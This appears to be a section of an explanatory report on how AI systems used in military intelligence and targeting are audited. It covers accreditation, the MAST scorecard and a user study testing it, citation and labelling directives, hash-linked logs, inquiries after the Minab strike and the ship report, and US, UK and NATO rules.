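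Which argument is stronger depends on what the system does and how much time its user has:

| Use | What the user needs most |
|---|---|
| Shooting down an incoming missile within seconds | Thorough tests in similar conditions, and training in when the system fails |
| Searching 10,000 buildings to decide where to send a drone | Error rates measured in that area |
| Proposing a strike on a fixed building | Current evidence about the building, independent sources and time to check them, as well as a tested system |
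| Writing an intelligence report with a language model | A source for each claim, which a person has opened |
| Finding the cause of an error afterwards | Logs, the original model and data, and explanation methods |

Wood's argument is strongest in the first row, and the argument for giving commanders reasons they can examine is strongest in the third and fourth rows. The two sides largely agree in the last row, because Wood also wants engineers to have explanations when they investigate a fault.

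A supplier could easily satisfy a rule that a system "must be explainable" with a heat map that no commander can use. For systems that propose strikes, an army could instead require the supplier to test the explanations with the officers who will use them, under the time limits they will face. The explanations would pass only if the officers accepted fewer wrong targets with them than without them.

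## How systems and products are audited

If an army wants its officers to accept fewer wrong targets, someone other than the supplier needs to check whether they do. In an audit, someone who did not build a system or write a report examines it against a stated standard. Auditors can examine a system before anyone uses it, check the products it helps to make, and investigate after an error.

### Documents, tests and accreditation before use

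An auditor usually begins with the developer's documents. A datasheet describes a dataset, including who collected it, how, and who labelled it. A model card describes a model's type, intended uses and test results under different conditions. For the detector that flagged Building 14, the datasheet would give the number of training images from forests, and the model card would give separate error rates for forest and desert. An auditor can easily spot a missing figure but can't tell whether a stated figure is correct without testing the model.

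An independent test uses labelled sites that the supplier has never seen. The number of sites depends on the claim. Suppose an agency wants to be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of a system's strike nominations are wrong. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of n correct nominations in a row would be 0.99ⁿ, so the agency needs:

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

That requires 299 nominations with no errors, or 473 with one. Testers have to know what was actually at each site, and few armies have inspected that many enemy sites. The calculation assumes that the cases are independent and resemble those the system will meet in use, so 299 pictures of 30 warehouses would provide much less evidence.

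Accreditation is an official decision, based on such documents and tests, that a system may be used for a stated purpose. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) analyses US satellite imagery and took over the imagery part of Maven in 2023. In June 2024 it announced a pilot scheme called Accreditation of GEOINT (geospatial intelligence) AI Models, meant to give the agency a common way to evaluate such models and their risks. An outsider cannot tell from the announcement whether Maven's detectors have gone through the scheme.

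An accreditation becomes less reliable the more the system or its use differs from what was tested. Approving a detector to search a province for buildings worth a closer look doesn't justify using it to propose strikes, and a software update can make the test results obsolete. Accrediting a model also would not have corrected the database entry for the school in Minab, because the fault was in the data the system received.

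### A scorecard based on Directive 203

The Multisource AI Scorecard Table (MAST) is a tool for rating AI systems against the nine standards of Directive 203. A group from a 2019 exchange programme between government and industry devised MAST, according to *PADTHAI-MM* (2024), which develops it into a design method. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) sponsored the programme on ODNI's behalf.

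*Multisource AI Scorecard Table for System Evaluation* (Blasch, Sung and Nguyen, 2021) describes a scorecard on which a rater scores a system from 0 ("poor") to 3 ("excellent") on each of a set of standards. The paper includes sample scorecards for three existing tools, among them ACT, which links chat messages to moving objects in surveillance video, and WATCHMAN, which searches and combines material from more than 30 sources.

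| Standard | A question for an AI system | ACT | WATCHMAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sourcing | Can the user see where the data came from and how credible it is? | 3 | 3 |
| Uncertainty | Does the output include its uncertainty? | 2 | 2 |
| Distinguishing | Can the user tell source material from the system's results? | 1 | 3 |
| Alternatives | Does the system offer other possible answers? | 0 | 3 |
| Relevance | Does it meet the user's need? | 2 | 3 |
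| Logic | Can the user follow how it reached the result? | 2 | 3 |
| Consistency | Can the user see why a result changed? | 2 | 3 |
| Accuracy | Are its judgments clear and correct? | 3 | 2 |
| Visual material | Do the displays help? | 2 | 3 |
| Total | | 17 | 25 |

The questions are simplified, and the totals are the sums of the published ratings. Blasch and colleagues call the scorecards notional because they are based on earlier reports about the tools rather than on new tests.

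The scorecard gives developers specific faults to fix. A third tool, MIDAT, also did poorly on alternatives, and the paper treats this as a reason for MIDAT's developers and users to discuss what the system needs. But the accuracy row is weak because it gives no error rate. ACT received the top rating because a user can check its timing and results by eye. Directive 203's accuracy standard partly concerns making clear judgments that someone can check later, so software can score well on it even when nobody has measured how often the software is wrong.

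The scorecard also has no pass mark. Blasch and colleagues accept ACT's zero for alternatives because its users have little time to consider options, and they let each user decide what is good enough. An agency that buys on the total score could therefore choose a system that scored zero in the row that matters most. For software that proposes strikes, it would be safer to set separate minimums for sourcing, uncertainty and alternatives, and to require a measured error rate.

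### What happened when officers and analysts used it

*Evaluating Trustworthiness of AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems* (Salehi, Ba and colleagues, 2023) tested whether systems designed to score well on MAST earn more trust and lead to better work. The research team included two of the scorecard's creators, Blasch and Sung. The team built two systems, each in a "rich" version with features meant to satisfy the nine standards and a "basic" version that worked more like a black box.

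The first system compared two face photographs and advised whether they showed the same person. Its rich version added the software's confidence and a page of details about its performance. 146 US airport security officers took part, 73 for each version. Each officer judged 80 pairs, half of them difficult, and made a decision before seeing the software's advice.

The second system summarised and grouped documents, and only its rich version let analysts open the originals. Twenty-three DHS intelligence analysts, 11 with the rich version and 12 with the basic one, used it to find a terrorist plot in an invented city and write a 250-word report. The documents contained false leads. Four researchers scored each report against the correct answer.

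In both experiments, participants rated the system from 1 to 4 on each standard, so totals could run from 9 to 36.

| Average result | Faces, rich | Faces, basic | Documents, rich | Documents, basic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAST total | 26.5 | 21.0 | 27.8 | 19.9 |
| Trust, first questionnaire | 4.62 | 4.18 | 5.11 | 4.42 |
| Trust, second questionnaire | 4.26 | 4.00 | 4.57 | 3.73 |
| Performance | 77% correct | 75% correct | 2.82 (report score) | 3.33 (report score) |
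| Response time | 13.3 s | 11.3 s | 274 s | 214 s |

The rich versions received significantly higher MAST totals in both experiments. Trust was significantly higher only for the face system, and only on the first questionnaire. However, the rich version of the document system also scored significantly higher on one part of the second questionnaire, about the system's purpose. Performance did not improve significantly in either experiment, and the officers took significantly longer with the rich version. The second experiment had only 23 analysts and could have missed a small or medium effect on performance, so it is weak evidence that original documents don't help.

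The face experiment also revealed a problem with asking users to fill in the scorecard. Officers gave the rich version 2.82 for accuracy and the basic version 2.42, although the software made similar errors in both. They seem to have rewarded the information on the screen rather than the quality of the advice. Officers working with either version did no better than the software alone, which was right in about 60% of difficult cases and more than 95% of easy ones, or roughly 78% overall.

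People who gave high MAST ratings also tended to report high trust, and Salehi and colleagues conclude that the scorecard can help developers design systems that people trust. They warn that some practitioners confuse trust with trustworthiness. A supplier could use the scorecard to make an unreliable detector more convincing. An agency should therefore have auditors with access to the test data fill in the scorecard, and treat users' ratings as evidence of how trustworthy the system seems to them.

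### Reviewing and citing each product

An AI system that tests well can still produce a wrong report. Directive 203 requires each intelligence agency to evaluate its products against the nine standards, and reviewers often do this by grading a sample. If one report in 100 contains a serious AI error, a random sample of 20 has an 18% chance of including one, and a sample of 100 has a 63% chance. Sampling can show an agency whether its reports are improving, but it will miss most individual errors. To catch an error before release, a second analyst has to open the sources and check that no claim is stronger than its source supports.

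Citation rules determine what that second analyst can open. *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* (Directive 206) allows ODNI to issue a separate standard for new kinds of source that don't fit the usual citation format. The standard for public and commercial information is Intelligence Community Standard 206-01. Pangea Research dates the original to 2017, and ODNI released the current version publicly in March 2025, according to its database. The reason given in the standard, as quoted by MeriTalk, a government technology site, is the growth of public and commercial data and the "increasing utility" of AI.

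The standard requires a note on AI tools. In a report on a ship, an invented example might read: "Summary by [tool and version], 4 May, from the three news articles listed. The analyst compared it with the originals." A reviewer could use this note to repeat the comparison.

Standard 206-01 was written for open-source information, but the chatbot in the case of the Chinese ship combined such information with secret signals intelligence. Directive 206 requires analysts to cite signals intelligence, but Pangea Research points out that neither that directive nor Directive 203 includes instructions for documenting the use of an AI tool. An analyst could therefore cite an intercept correctly without mentioning that a chatbot had interpreted it, and even a complete citation doesn't prove that anyone checked the source.

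### Labels on machine-generated products

Directive 505 fills part of that gap by requiring disclosure of the use of AI. NGA has gone further with some products. In 2025 its director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, said the agency was circulating intelligence made with "no human hands", in a standard template that marks it as such for the reader.

A label on a whole report gives the reader a reason to look more closely but doesn't show where to look. "Produced with AI" could mean that a chatbot corrected the spelling or decided what a ship was carrying. If nearly every report carries the same words, readers will probably stop noticing them. It would be more useful to mark each sentence that contains a machine's judgment and name the person who checked it. The mark also has to stay with the sentence when someone copies it into a briefing, or the next reader will mistake the machine's judgment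 for an analyst's.

### What the log has to contain

Citations and labels are for readers. An auditor needs a log, which software should write automatically while the analyst works. For a report drafted with a language model, it should contain at least the following:

| Record | Question it helps an auditor answer |
|---|---|
| Model, version and settings | Did the software change after its last test? |
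| The full prompt, including standing instructions | Did the question suggest the answer? |
| Each retrieved document, with a hash | What could the model have used, and has anyone changed it since? |
| The model's complete output | What did it write before anyone edited it? |
| Every edit, with a name and time | Who removed the word "possible"? |
| Documents the reviewer opened, and the approval | Did anyone check the sources? |

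The log has to include the output itself because a model's answers vary from run to run and a supplier can retire a version within months. It also has to cover every use of AI in producing the report, from the first question to the final formatting.

After a serious mistake, someone may want to change the log. Software can make this detectable by linking the entries. For entry e number t, it calculates:

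h_t = H(h_{t−1}, e_t)

H is a hash function, as in content credentials, and h_{t−1} is the code from the previous entry. If someone alters an old entry, its code no longer matches, and neither do the codes after it. An administrator who controls the whole log could recalculate them all, so the agency should regularly send the latest code to an office the administrator doesn't control. This protects the record of what people and software did, but it can't reveal whether a statement was already false when the analyst entered it.

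### Inquiries after an error

The command that made the error can usually investigate first because it already has the logs, people and security clearances, but it also has the most to lose from the findings. According to CNN's account of the preliminary findings on Minab, relayed by Air Force Times, Central Command created the target's coordinates from outdated intelligence that the Defense Intelligence Agency had supplied. The central question for the inquiries was whether a person had verified the target. Each organisation could have assumed that the other had done so, though no public finding establishes this. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Maven, said there was no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence, according to The Decoder.

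An inspector general works inside a department but reports to both its head and Congress. The Pentagon's inspector general took part in a joint evaluation of how NGA had integrated Maven, dated 10 February 2026, 18 days before the strike on the school. The evaluation is classified, so outsiders can't tell whether it included a warning about old data. It is listed in the Department of War Office of Inspector General's *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations* (2026), a memo of 29 June. ("Department of War" is the Defense Department's secondary name.) The memo opens a review of whether officials have acted on recommendations from five earlier reports, two of them about quantum technology. The review may help to fix known problems, but its stated purpose does not include investigating Minab or the ship.

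Inspectors general have a legal right of access to personnel and records, but the defense secretary can halt an investigation on national security grounds and must then explain why to Congress. The independence of the inspector general's office is also in dispute. In *Warren Warns Hegseth Against Going After Former Joint Chiefs Chairman General Milley*, Senator Elizabeth Warren's office criticises the removal of the previous inspector general, Robert Storch, and argues that it would undermine accountability. Warren is a political opponent of the administration, and the inspector general's office has continued to evaluate AI programmes since Storch's removal. Its evaluation of Maven is classified, so nobody outside the office can judge how critical it was.

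The Government Accountability Office (GAO) works for Congress and is independent of the Pentagon. In 2021 it published a framework for auditing AI, with sections on governance, data, performance and monitoring. It also criticised the old targeting database years before the strike. But its access to intelligence is limited. Under ODNI's Directive 114, agencies generally do not give GAO information for reviews of intelligence analysis and analytical techniques, which would include a review of a report like the one on the ship.

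IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) also reported a letter from three Democratic senators that covers Minab as well as the ship. In it, the senators ask Hegseth and the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, to give inspectors general unrestricted access and to make more of the findings public, according to Gulf News. As members of the minority party, the senators cannot compel officials to testify without majority support. They also wrote that strong tradecraft should ensure that no intelligence product contains AI-generated errors. No system of checks can guarantee that, and it would be more useful to set a target error rate and measure performance against it.

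Congress depends partly on reports from the Pentagon, which now uses AI to write some of them. *Pentagon boasts of using AI to write reports mandated by Congress* (2026) found it unclear how the department checks those reports for accuracy. It gives the example of the consulting firm KPMG, which withdrew a report on business uses of AI because the case studies contained AI-generated errors.

Outsiders have learned far more about Minab than about the ship, mainly because much of the evidence was outside the government's control. Anyone could examine satellite images of the school or find its website, but no such evidence is available for the ship, which has not been named. No one has published a log that would show what the software contributed in either case.

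### The rules now in force in the United States

The most recent presidential policy, National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, tells national security agencies to adopt AI faster. Donald Trump signed it on 5 June 2026, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026) lists the memorandum's four "pillars", one of which is that AI systems should be reliable, robust and controllable. An auditor would still need a test to decide whether a system had met that goal.

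The memorandum also replaced the Biden administration's National Security Memorandum 25 "and associated guidance". ODNI issued Directive 505 in 2025, while the Biden memorandum was in force. If the directive counts as associated guidance, its requirements to label AI-generated material and keep it traceable may have lapsed. Directives 203 and 206 are much older and do not depend on either memorandum.

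Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 is an order to Pentagon staff. Hindustan Times' *How AI 'almost started a war' between US and China* quotes its aim of putting leading models in the hands of three million personnel "at all classification levels". The strategy calls for new commercial models to reach users within 30 days of their public release. It lists testing, evaluation and certification among the possible obstacles to speed, and it sets up a board that can waive requirements not set by statute. The board could therefore waive an internal rule requiring tests before a model is used.

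Congress has set one requirement that that board has no power over. The defence authorisation act for 2026, which became law in December 2025, orders the Pentagon to create a team to oversee AI models. By June 2027 the department must have a common framework for assessing them, and by January 2028 it must have used the framework to assess its major AI systems.

| Rule | Who must follow it | What an auditor can use |
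|---|---|---|
| Directives 203 and 206 | Intelligence agencies | Nine standards for analysis, and a citation for each source |
| Standard 206-01 | Intelligence agencies | Details of AI tools used with public or commercial information |
| Directive 505 (status uncertain since June 2026) | Intelligence agencies | Labels and traceable data, where practicable |
| Presidential Memorandum 11 | National security agencies | General goals for reliability and control |
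| Pentagon AI strategy, January 2026 | Pentagon staff | Mainly deadlines for adoption |
| Defence authorisation act for 2026 | The Pentagon | A common assessment framework, due in June 2027 |

### Whether a single standard exists

After the report on the ship became public, The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China* repeated a claim by CNN's sources that the government has no single set of standards for verifying information from AI tools. The Hindustan Times attributed the same claim to intelligence experts. Both articles draw on Lillis and Cohen, so they count as one report of the claim.

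The claim is too strong for the intelligence agencies if taken literally. A false statement about a ship's cargo breaks Directive 203 whether an analyst or a chatbot wrote it, and Directive 206 would require a source for it. But neither directive specifies how to check a model's output, how many errors are acceptable or who must approve the result. If the sources meant that there is no common test of this kind, the published rules support them. Congress also probably would not have ordered the Pentagon to write an assessment framework if the Pentagon already had a satisfactory one.

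The directives may not have covered the report on the ship. The intelligence staff of a special operations command is not one of the 18 organisations in the US intelligence community, although military rules can extend the same standards to it. A Pentagon official told The Daily Beast that the department was committed to "rigorous verification of all intelligence inputs", but named no standard that the analyst should have followed.

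### The United Kingdom and NATO

The UK Ministry of Defence has a more unified rule for its own systems. JSP 936, its directive on dependable AI, dates from November 2024 and is mandatory across the ministry. It covers a system from design to retirement and makes named senior officers responsible for the system's safe and ethical use. A British auditor can therefore start from one document, but checking a system against it won't show whether a particular report is right. The Probability Yardstick covers how reports express likelihood. After an error, Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee can question the agencies, but it generally cannot examine an ongoing operation.

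NATO adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI in 2021, including reliability and "explainability and traceability", and revised its AI strategy in 2024. The principles are political commitments and are not legally binding. NATO has bought its own version of the Maven Smart System. If a target nomination in that system combines data from several allies, each ally may have checked its own contribution under different rules, and an auditor from one country has no automatic right to see another country's logs. The EU's AI Act excludes systems used solely for military purposes.

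Allies would find it easier to agree on a shared test set than on a shared law. They could each contribute inspected sites, run every detector on all of them and exchange only the error rates, although even a list of inspected sites may be secret.

### One report through all the checks

Suppose a language model drafted a report that reads: "Building 14 is likely (55–80%) to be a missile store. A satellite image and a human source support this judgment." The label is correct and the log is complete, but the report has six hidden faults.

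| Fault | Independent test before use | Source review before release | Log |
|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier tested the detector on buildings it had trained on | Catches it, if the test uses a new region | Misses it | Misses it |
| The supplier changed the detector after accreditation | Misses it | Misses it | Catches it |
| The language model changed the informant's "crates" to "missile crates" | Gives only a general error rate | Catches it, if the reviewer opens the informant's report | Catches it, if someone compares the draft with the source |
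| The informant had only seen the satellite image | Misses it | Catches it, if the file mentions this and the reviewer may read it | Misses it |
| The missiles left after the satellite passed | Misses it | Shows the image's age but not the move | Misses it |
| The enemy built a decoy and had someone describe it to the informant | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |

None of these faults can be detected from the label alone. Applying MAST might show that the system offers no alternative to "missile store", which would be a good reason to ask what else the building could be.

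The most important repair is in the fourth row, where the probability falls from 74% to 36% and the reviewer would have to change "likely" to "unlikely". Repairing the fifth fault requires a new image. Even a new image might not reveal the sixth, because a good decoy looks the same in every picture and the informant honestly believes the story. An inquiry after a strike could reconstruct the first four faults from tests, files and logs, but would probably need someone at the site to discover the decoy.

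### The cost in time

Commanders can reasonably object that all this is too slow for a war. The face-matching trial partly supports them, since officers with the fuller display took 18% longer per decision and were not significantly more accurate. Blasch and colleagues also concede that transparency can raise development costs, complicate the screen and slow the software. The Pentagon's January strategy treats delay itself as a danger, because an adversary that adopts AI faster may win.

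Most audit work can be done without making a commander wait. Auditors can test a detector in peacetime, software can write the log in the background, and reviewers can grade samples afterwards. Only the source check has to come before release, and an agency can reserve the full version of that check for reports that may lead to the use of force. In the case of the ship, the check came when aircraft were reportedly already in the air. A second analyst could probably have checked the manifest before the report went out in far less time than it took to plan the interception.

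This reply depends on having people who can do the checking. Shanahan described targeting as a moribund career field and said that in 2017 he could already barely find people for it. The reply is also weaker when models change often. If a full test takes three weeks and a new model arrives every 30 days, each version is in use for only about nine days after its test ends. An agency can shorten the test by running every new version automatically through a fixed set of secret cases, which might take hours. Analysts can keep using the old version until the new one passes.
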